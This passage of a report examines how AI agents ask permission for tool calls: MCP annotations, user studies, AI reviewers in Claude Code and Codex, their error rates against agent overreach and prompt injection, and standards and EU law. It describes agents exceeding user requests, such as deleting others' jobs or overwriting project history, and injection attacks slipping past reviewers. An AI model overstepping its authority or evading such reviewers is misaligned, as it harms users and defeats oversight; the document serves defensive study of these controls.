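3. If the server needs an answer and can't get one, it refuses the call.
4. Otherwise, the call runs without approval.

For example, a `delete_file` tool with no confirmation of its own needs approval in Visual Studio Code but runs without it in Cline, a coding agent. Across the applications, 60.7% of pairs ended in a call without approval. This is close to the share of applications that never prompt (64%), so the servers' own checks add little. The 60.7% figure depends heavily on which applications are included, and adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. It also counts every application equally, regardless of how many people use it.

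The researchers then calculated how three changes would affect the 25 applications. The last column covers harmless tools that a simple program had flagged as possibly destructive, mostly based on their names and descriptions.

| Rule | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
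| Every host displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse destructive calls unless the user answers through the host | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Displaying servers' questions would achieve little because so few servers send any. Having servers refuse would make most destructive tools unusable, even in some hosts that had obtained the user's approval, because the server can't detect that approval. The researchers suggest that MCP should let a host declare that it obtains approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

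Prompting unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive is much more effective, but it could produce many needless prompts. Suppose an agent makes ten calls to harmless flagged tools for every destructive call, and calls are spread across tools and hosts in the same way as the pairs. For each destructive call, the new rule would then add 0.55 prompts before destructive actions and five before harmless ones, or about nine needless prompts for each destructive call it newly stops. Developers of harmless tools could remove many of these prompts by adding accurate labels.

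The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that the server doesn't confirm and that their authors labelled read-only or non-destructive. The rule relies on the author's label in these cases, so applying it more consistently would not help. Including destructive tools that the program failed to flag raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The 5.4% could also grow if hosts adopted the rule. Authors chose the current labels when labeling a tool non-destructive had almost no effect in these hosts. If that label removed prompts, authors would gain more from applying it falsely. Hosts could limit this by skipping prompts only for read-only tools.

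### Users who approve each action or write their own rules

Prompts help only if users refuse the right actions, and the early studies of phone permissions found that few people paid attention to the prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of involving users. Its 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

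One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | AI reviewer | User's own rules |
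|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most of the necessary actions went ahead in every group. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with the AI reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

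The rules blocked few unrequested actions because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The 35 participants in this group faced 245 unrequested actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. These made up about 90% of the unrequested actions that ran.

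Participants with rules approved 67% of the prompts they saw for unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with the AI reviewer. Selection could explain some of this gap, because people who objected to a whole category could choose "never" and avoid the prompts. But blocks from "never" rules already count towards the rules group's overall result of 40%, so selection alone doesn't explain why that result was worse. Participants may have felt that writing rules had already made them safe. The experiment did not test this, although all three groups reported a high sense of control.

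Broad categories were another difficulty. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the agent from booking a ride the user had asked for. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only two actions, both unrequested, but participants had no way of knowing this, and only ten of 35 chose it. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's decisions, such as allowing messages to one person after the user has repeatedly approved them.

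The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to users, but participants approved almost half of the resulting prompts, so the result reflects users' decisions more than the reviewer's. If the reviewer had refused every action it referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also three necessary actions.

Participants had no real money or data at stake, and they may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. For example, 88% of those who decided on each action themselves let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The groups stay in the same order when that call is excluded, with approval rates of 32% for people who decided on each action, 40% with the AI reviewer and 61% with rules. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment. The gap was similar in the original sample, although that sample had just 16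 people with rules.

### A model that classifies tools from their descriptions

A user's rule against deletion works only if the host knows which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. Yan also built a system in which a language model labels what each tool can do, based on its name, description and inputs. The host's calls pass through this system, which applies the user's rules.

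Three people had labelled 120 tools from the same information. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of these tools but matched the full set of action labels for only 69%. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on a typical collection. Searching for keywords was much less accurate, matching the full set of labels for 43% of all 120 tools, compared with 73% for the model.

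If the model fails to recognize a deletion tool, an agent can use it despite the user's rule. If it mistakes a harmless tool for a deletion tool, the user loses a useful function or sees a needless prompt. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model's classification was uncertain reduced the first rate to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

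Suppose a company connects 200 tools, of which 50 can delete data. Without the fallback, the model would miss seven deletion tools and wrongly stop six harmless ones. With the fallback, it would be expected to miss 5.5 and wrongly stop 10.5. For each additional deletion tool caught, the company must therefore deal with three more harmless tools that were wrongly stopped. That seems worthwhile for permanent deletion but less so for minor changes.

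The fallback helped only a little because the model's confidence was rarely low, even when it was wrong. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels in different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. The system stores its first answer for later use, which keeps the user's rules consistent but can preserve a mistake.

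With this approach, the tool's author no longer chooses the label, but the label still depends on the author's description of the tool. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Its labels, like all fixed labels, also work poorly for general-purpose tools.

### How these designs compare with others

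Permission systems differ in how users state a rule, how software interprets it and how software enforces it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals on these three steps. In Yan's system, the user chooses from fixed options, a model works out which tools each rule covers, and an ordinary program enforces the rules. In RATION, described earlier, a model takes the limits from the user's request, so the user has less to do. Both systems can misinterpret what the user wants, even if the program that enforces the rules works perfectly.

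Michael and Roesner found three common aims in the proposals. Twelve reduced the user's work, 11 expressed rules in a precise formal language, and 12 enforced the rules without leaving the decision to a model. None fully achieved all three. People's first choices may not suit every later situation, but only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask the user often or to have a model decide with little explanation. In Claude, for example, the researchers set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. They found in a technical log that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. A user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked, though skipping the prompt may have been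 sensible because creating a draft is fairly harmless. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Codex had a clearer setting for its AI reviewer. The reviewer was off by default, and users could only turn it on for all tools at once.

### AI reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic has since made AI review the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or Visual Studio Code start in "auto mode" on every plan unless a setting changes this. In this mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. OpenAI offers a similar feature for Codex called Auto-review, but users have to turn it on. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions, recommends starting with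 prompts to the user for most tasks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the reviewer worked in March 2026. The agent could read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Other actions, including calls to outside tools, went through a quick check that was biased towards blocking. If this check flagged an action, the model reviewed it again more carefully. The reviewer compared the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user had asked for. In one example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

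Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't talk it into approving something, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. However, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that does see tool results and can occasionally look up missing information itself. This gives it more context but presumably also more exposure to hidden instructions.

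Codex's reviewer sets the risk level itself, for each action instead of for a whole tool. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. The reviewer could therefore allow or deny the same deletion depending on what the user had requested.

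The tool's author still has some influence in Codex, because the reviewer considers only actions that already need approval. Whether a call to an outside tool needs approval depends on the tool's annotations or on an approval setting. A destructive annotation always triggers approval, even if the author has also marked the tool read-only. But if the author leaves out the destructive annotation and marks the tool read-only, the reviewer may never see the call. Claude Code's design in March depended less on authors, because it sent calls to outside tools for review by default.

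Claude Code and Codex both treat a missing answer from the reviewer as a refusal. After a denial, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, while Codex interrupts the agent after repeated denials.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for their reviewers. OpenAI's are in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's are in the March article and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

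| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August | Dangerous commands, one for each of 1,053 human testers | Missed 11% |
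| Claude Code, August | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| Codex, April | Artificial cases of an agent doing too much | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April | Artificial prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. The 17% is the most relevant to everyday use because the actions came from real sessions, but it represents only nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

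In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The reviewer treats the clean-up request as permission. A more accurate risk label on the tool wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the reviewer had already recognised the risk.

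False alarms are less of a problem when an AI reviewer makes the decision than when a user does. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions it reviews is dangerous, and that, as in the March figures, it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. In 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. More than four in five of its blocks would be mistakes, but the agent could usually respond to them by making another attempt, without taking up a person's time.

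OpenAI's most prominent statistic, a 99.1% approval rate for requests from its own staff's sessions, is weak evidence of the reviewer's accuracy because it doesn't show how many of the approved actions were safe. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The sandbox therefore spared users far more prompts than the reviewer did.

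The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injections covers only three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. They also warn that Auto-review is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless.

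#### Comparison with human approval

In Anthropic's August study, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval prompt. Only 13.6% refused it, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They refused just six commands that the AI reviewer allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the AI reviewer alone.

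The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were working in a test environment, where they had little to lose. Programmers working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic also has a reason to promote auto mode, because it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. The study is good evidence that an AI reviewer does better than people who approve prompts out of habit, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer would do better than an expert who examines a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

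Users seem to pay more attention when the question is worth answering. According to Anthropic, they reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan covers many actions and explains their purpose, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Hosts might therefore get better decisions by asking users about plans and a few serious actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the experiment's findings, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

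#### Harder tests

In July, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them without a reviewer. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no reviewer, so it gained much more from Auto-review and the sandbox that comes with it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change the result.

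Ambiguous tasks are much harder for an AI reviewer. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which researchers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 were types the reviewer doesn't check, such as edits inside the project. The reviewer still missed about 70% of the excessive actions it did check, and it blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Real tasks are usually clearer than these, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. But a user who gives vague instructions can expect more mistakes than the companies' main figures suggest.

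### What administrators can decide in advance

An organisation can settle some questions before a user or an AI reviewer has to consider them. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between defaults, which Codex users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't. Administrators can use requirements to limit what the sandbox allows, prevent Codex from reading certain files and list the MCP servers that users may enable. A server must match both the name and the command or web address on the list. This check identifies the server but doesn't detect changes to its code since the administrator approved it.

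Requirements can also forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but they can't allow one. If several rules apply to the same command, Codex applies the strictest. A mistake in these rules can therefore cause unnecessary prompts or blocked work, but it can't remove a protection that another rule provides.

Administrators have more freedom with the AI reviewer. They can require its use or let users choose manual approval, and they can replace part of its instructions with the company's own definitions of risk. In OpenAI's example, a company tells the reviewer to treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk and lists the internal sites it trusts. This uses the deployer's knowledge of its own systems, but a manager who wants fewer interruptions could list too many sites as trusted.

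Anthropic's Claude Code has similar controls. An organisation can tell the reviewer which code repositories, storage locations and web domains it trusts. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the reviewer sees the action. A hospital could therefore require the agent to ask before sending anything to an outside address, even if the reviewer would consider the message safe. Administrators can also disable auto mode and the mode that skips permission prompts, and users can't override this.

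Central policies apply only if the software receives them. Codex saves a copy of requirements that an administrator sets online, but if it has no valid copy and can't download one, it runs without them. OpenAI also supports a requirements file on the user's computer, which is a better place for rules that must always apply because it doesn't need to be downloaded.

Administrators also need to find out when their rules are wrong. OpenAI logs its employees' Codex sessions, including their requests, the tools used and the approval decisions. When its security software reports something unusual, an AI agent examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The team can then distinguish an attack from an innocent mistake, and could tighten a rule that had let a harmful action through. But a log can't undo a deletion or recall an email, so irreversible actions most need a prompt or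 a ban beforehand.

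## Standards bodies and a shared vocabulary of risk

An administrator can require approval for every destructive tool, but the rule works only if the people who label tools agree on what "destructive" means. A standard can define terms for risk and set a test for applying them. For example, a tool might count as destructive if its user can't restore the old data within 30 days. The standard can also require proof, such as a signed report from a laboratory that ran one version of `delete_file` on sample files and then tried to recover them.

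MCP defines terms for risk and offers a rough test for applying them, but it has no way to prove that a label is correct. Its definitions don't settle whether "destructive" covers moving a file to the trash or sending an email, so marketplaces apply the term differently. According to Model Context Protocol, the project began requiring conformance tests in 2026 before a change to the protocol becomes final. These tests check whether software follows the protocol, so one could confirm that a server sends `readOnlyHint` as true or false, but not that the value is correct.

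### The dispute over untrusted labels

In February 2025, a month before MCP gained annotations, bilby91 (2025) proposed a simpler label in *Add sensitive flag for the Tool*. Crunchloop was building servers for its customers' staff and had instructed the model to ask for confirmation before certain actions, but the model didn't always do so. With a `sensitive` flag, the host would ask instead of the model. Tools without the flag would count as non-sensitive, so an author who did nothing would avoid prompts, though MCP's designers later chose the opposite default.

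The annotations MCP adopted in March 2025 also met resistance. According to Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered what they should do with it if they couldn't. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

Hosmer's rule is stricter than it needs to be. A false read-only label may lead a host to let an agent delete files without asking the user, while a false destructive label only causes an unnecessary prompt. A host can therefore act on any label that makes it more cautious, whoever wrote it. This only partly answers Spahr-Summers, because a host that follows MCP's cautious defaults already prompts for unlabelled tools.

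The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much to rely on it. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification still includes no test for which servers to trust, so two hosts can both follow it and treat the same annotation differently.

### Hint or contract

In March 2026, the MCP project suggested five questions for judging any new annotation:

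1. What would a host do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful if the host doesn't trust the server?
3. Could a custom metadata field do the same job?
4. Does it help a host reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which something enforces?

An annotation that rates each tool's risk from 1 to 5 would do badly on these questions. A host wouldn't know from the number alone what to do differently at 3 and at 4. It could act on a 5 from an unknown server, but not on a 1. A company that runs both its servers and its hosts could already put the number in a custom field. The host also couldn't tell from the number whether a tool reads private data or sends data out, so the rating would be little help in judging combinations of tools. A bank that wants every level 5 action to wait for approval needs a contract, which the rating isn't.

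According to the MCP project, if an annotation is useful only when it is true, the protection should come from the authorisation system, the network connection or the software that runs the tool. For example, OAuth permissions can limit what a tool can do in a user's account. MCP also lets a server list only the tools that a caller's permissions cover, so an agent with read-only access need never see `delete_file`. GitHub's server has a read-only mode for a similar purpose, and about 17% of users turn it on.

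By this standard, the read-only annotation is an awkward hint, because its main use is to skip an approval prompt, which is safe only if the label is true. A host that skips prompts for any installed server's read-only tools relies on a contract that nobody enforces. Marketplaces that reject false labels enforce it to some extent, but only for the tools they list.

### Proposals for new annotations

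Developers want to add to the four existing labels. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026, reports six proposals to change annotations and puts four drafts on the interest group's agenda. A proposal becomes a draft when a project maintainer agrees to sponsor it. Three of the proposals that were open in March had no sponsor.

| Proposal | What it would add | Stage in March or April 2026 |
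|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Labels for one particular call, based on its inputs | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Labels for the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of tool labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft |
| SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561 | `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint` | No sponsor |

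#### Labels for a single call

Sam Morrow of GitHub, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, addresses tools that can do several things. A `manage_files` tool that both reads and deletes has to carry a destructive label all the time, so users see prompts before harmless reads. Under the proposal:

1. The host sends the server the tool's name and the inputs it intends to use.
2. The server returns the tool's definition with annotations for that call, such as read-only if the agent is just opening a file.
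3. The host uses these annotations to decide whether to ask the user. If it skips the check, it relies on the tool's ordinary label, which should describe the worst case.

The host could later use the same exchange to check which permissions a call needs. Morrow explains that GitHub's server has to request access to private code even when a user wants only public code, because it can't vary the request by call.

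Labelling calls would remove many needless prompts, but it would also let a dishonest author publish a cautious label, pass a marketplace's review, and then have the server label each deletion as read-only just before it happens. A reviewer who compares stored definitions would never see those later labels. Hosts could reduce this risk by accepting a label milder than the published one only from servers whose call labels someone has tested.

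The server returns the tool's full definition, including the inputs it accepts. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who reviewed the proposal, pointed out that if those inputs have changed, the call the host just checked may no longer be valid.

#### Labels for data

Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, which would let a server label the results a tool returns, down to individual items in a list of search results. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a yes-or-no warning would stay on once any result had triggered it. If s is the sensitivity of the newest result, w is its warning, and S and W are the values for the whole session, then

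S(new) = max(S(old), s)

W(new) = W(old) or w

Suppose an agent reads a public web page with a sensitivity of 0, a salary spreadsheet rated 3 and a lunch menu rated 0. The session's sensitivity stays at 3 after the agent reads the menu, so a host could stop `send_message` from contacting anyone outside the company. This would deal with harmful combinations that labels on individual tools don't cover.

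The drawback is that a long session will probably reach a high level and stay there, which could trigger a prompt before every outgoing message. The server also still supplies the labels, so an attacker's server could mark planted instructions as trustworthy. The operator of an honest email server has much less reason to hide that a message came from a stranger.

Some of this already exists as trial code. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a software kit that lets servers label medical, personal and financial data, credentials, and the severity of an action's outcome. The severity label is closer to a risk level than anything in MCP today.

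Model Context Protocol also describes two narrower labels. An `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, which the open-world annotation currently groups with tools that read untrusted content. A `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to a trash folder from deleting it permanently. A reviewer could test whether either label is accurate, so they would probably cause fewer disputes than a broad word like "destructive".

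### Progress by December 2026

None of these proposals has changed the specification. The July 2026 release overhauled how clients and servers exchange messages, but Model Context Protocol lists no changes to annotations. A draft of the next release also had none as of late November, and the project's index of accepted and final proposals included none of the seven in the table.

The next release is due on 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release, so the deadline for this one is mid-January. A proposal finalized later would wait until September 2027, two and a half years after the original annotations appeared.

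That wait seems likely. In August, the Model Context Protocol project announced five priority areas, including agent identity and better handling of tool results, and said maintainers would review proposals in those areas first. Annotations are not a priority area, although labels on results might fit under one. Meanwhile, the interest group can test its ideas as an experimental extension, which hosts could adopt without waiting for a release.

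Adding new labels slowly has some merit, because many authors don't fill in the four that already exist, and each new label adds another chance for error.

### Who sits in the interest group

The Tool Annotations Interest Group had eight listed members in April 2026. Three worked for GitHub and two for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom had one each. The list included nobody from Anthropic or AWS, although the MCP project had named both companies as participants a month earlier. Morrow and Reichel lead the group, and between them they wrote two of the four drafts on its agenda.

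Microsoft has to decide what Visual Studio Code does with a label, and GitHub has to label the tools on its own server. People who do both jobs are less likely to propose a label that no host could use or no author could apply. But they have less reason to worry about a volunteer who maintains one small server, or a stranger who receives an agent's email.

GitHub, for example, knows which repositories are private, so it can label every result accurately. A volunteer whose server collects pages from a dozen websites may have no way to tell which pages are private. If hosts began to treat unlabelled results as suspicious, the volunteer's users would see more prompts than GitHub's, even if both tools were equally safe.

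The group can't impose this outcome, because it only makes recommendations and MCP's core maintainers decide what enters the specification. But the maintainers have limited time and will probably rely on the few people who have studied the subject.

A separate Security Interest Group gives the annotation group its security requirements. According to Model Context Protocol, the security group's own subjects include how to establish that a server is what it claims to be, whether a tool that changes after approval needs approving again, and how to keep records of tool calls so that nobody can secretly alter them. Proof of a server's identity would establish which server a label came from, but not whether the label was accurate.

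### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic created MCP and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation. As a result, no single AI company owns the protocol. The foundation promotes MCP, for example by running developer conferences and publishing explanations of new releases, such as *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026).

MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes an announcement from April, after the transfer, that Den Delimarsky, who worked for Anthropic, was joining David Soria Parra as a lead maintainer. The transfer therefore seems to have changed who owns the protocol more than who decides what its labels mean.

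MCP's final proposals include an extension for skills, so the maintainers' decisions now cover skills too. According to the annotation group's charter, information attached to skills may interact with tool annotations. This would be a chance to give skill authors a clearer declaration than the misleadingly named `allowed-tools` field.

The foundation could eventually certify labels, since it doesn't write the tools itself. But the companies that fund it sell both agents and tools, so they would be paying for checks on their own products.

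### The same argument about websites

Browser makers are also working on labels for tools. *WebMCP*, from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, describes how a web page can offer tools to an agent, much as an MCP server does. Its editors work for Microsoft and Google. The W3C, which sets web standards, has not adopted it as a standard.

W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records the group's May 2026 discussion of how to label actions that matter. One participant favoured "reversible", because a user can undo a draft email but not a sent one. A calendar invitation to other people was harder to classify. Another participant thought MCP's open-world label made no sense on the web, where everything is open. Benjamin VanderSloot disagreed and gave adding an item to a shopping cart as a counterexample. The participant who favoured "reversible" also suggested marking actions that other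 people would notice, which would cover the effects on outsiders that MCP's labels leave out.

The participants also disagreed about whether the label should be read by the model or by the software around it. Dominic Farolino suggested putting the warning in the tool's description, where the model would see it. The reply was that the label is for the surrounding software, which might hide certain tools from a model that isn't fully trusted. A fixed label suits that purpose better, because a simple program can apply it the same way every time. The group resolved only to identify use cases for such labels.

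By June, W3C was moving WebMCP to a working group, which can produce official standards, and the participants had agreed to seek privacy and security reviews (W3C, 2026). Google had released an early preview in Chrome in February. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group warns in its notes on the draft that widespread implementation could soon make the current design "effectively permanent". If WebMCP and MCP define a word like "destructive" differently, a company with both a website and a tool server may have to label the same action twice.

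### Official and industry standards

The best-known general standards give advice or rate something larger than a single action. In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten major risks of AI agents, with ways to reduce them. The list helps a reviewer look for problems but does not assign a risk level to a tool.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks, and each organisation sets its own risk scale. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, but the certification covers only its procedures, so a certified company could still give an action such as `delete_file`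 the wrong risk level.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked them to cover subjects such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The requirements apply to AI systems and the companies that provide them, and the request did not include a risk scale for individual tool calls.

In the Microsoft-funded white paper *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend something closer to a risk scale. They would score agents on features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools, according to how much damage a failure could do to systems, institutions and users' confidence. They also want permissions to change with an agent's behaviour and surroundings. The scores would apply to whole agents, so they would not settle the risk level of a new tool.

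FIPS 199, a NIST standard for US government computers, sets a common scale. Since 2004, agencies have rated the information they hold by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. NIST defines the levels, and each agency applies them to its own information.

### One scale or many

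A common scale makes tools comparable. Without one, the same action can be low, medium or high risk depending on the scale, as in the earlier example of a patient's record. A common scale also gives tool authors less room to choose a favourable rating. Suppose three independent scales each have a 20% chance of rating a risky tool "low". An author who can pick among them has a 49% chance of finding at least one that does. Real scales are not independent, so the author's advantage would be smaller, but it would still exist.

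The main objection is that a standards body can't know where a tool will run or what it will have access to. Tang and Saadé add that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance. Standards are also slow. A company that needs a label for payments today can't wait until September 2027, but it can put one in a custom field and later show the MCP project how well it worked.

Large firms could also capture the standards process, since they can afford to send people to meetings and comply with detailed requirements. But a deployer that writes its own scale can also serve its own interests, by defining "low" risk to include whatever it wants to run unattended.

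The strongest case is for common words and tests for what a tool does, with local ratings of what the tool can reach. FIPS 199 suggests a way to combine them. Suppose a standard label lists which properties an action can damage. Reading data and sending it elsewhere affects confidentiality, while editing affects integrity and deletion affects integrity and availability. The deployer has already rated its data for each property, and the action's level is the highest rating among the properties it affects:

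level = max I(p), for every property p that the action can damage

I(p) is the deployer's rating of the harm from damage to property p. If the deployer rates a customer database high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, a tool that exports its records is high risk and one that deletes them is moderate risk. Both tools are low risk on a test database rated low for all three properties. The tool's author never chooses the risk level, and a marketplace can test what the author does declare.

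The deployer could still rate its data too low, but it would have to do so for every tool that touches the data, which an auditor would notice more easily than one lenient label. The formula doesn't cover money or messages to outsiders, which would need properties of their own. It also rates each action separately, so a host would still have to track what an agent has read before letting it send anything.

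## Law, liability and outside auditors

A regulator can demand the reasons for a low risk rating, a court can make someone pay for any resulting harm, and an outside auditor can test whether the rating is accurate. The EU's AI Act makes limited use of these checks because it mostly leaves companies to classify their own systems.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. It classifies whole systems by their purpose, not individual tools by their effects. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list covers an agent that ranks job applicants but usually not one that can wipe a company's files with `delete_file`, so an agent's legal category is a poor guide to how dangerous its tools are.

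The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, does the classifying. It can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 6(3), which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

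1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. An agent that only copies details from CVs into a table might qualify for the exemption, but one that scores each applicant's personality would not.

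A provider that exempts its system avoids the high-risk duties, so it has much the same motive as an author who marks a tool read-only. But Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. An MCP author doesn't have to justify an annotation to anyone.

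The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close some loopholes. A provider couldn't avoid the high-risk category by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising them, or just by requiring a person to approve the system's output. If a provider split a recruiting agent into modules that each looked harmless, the Commission would assess them together. It would do the same for agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

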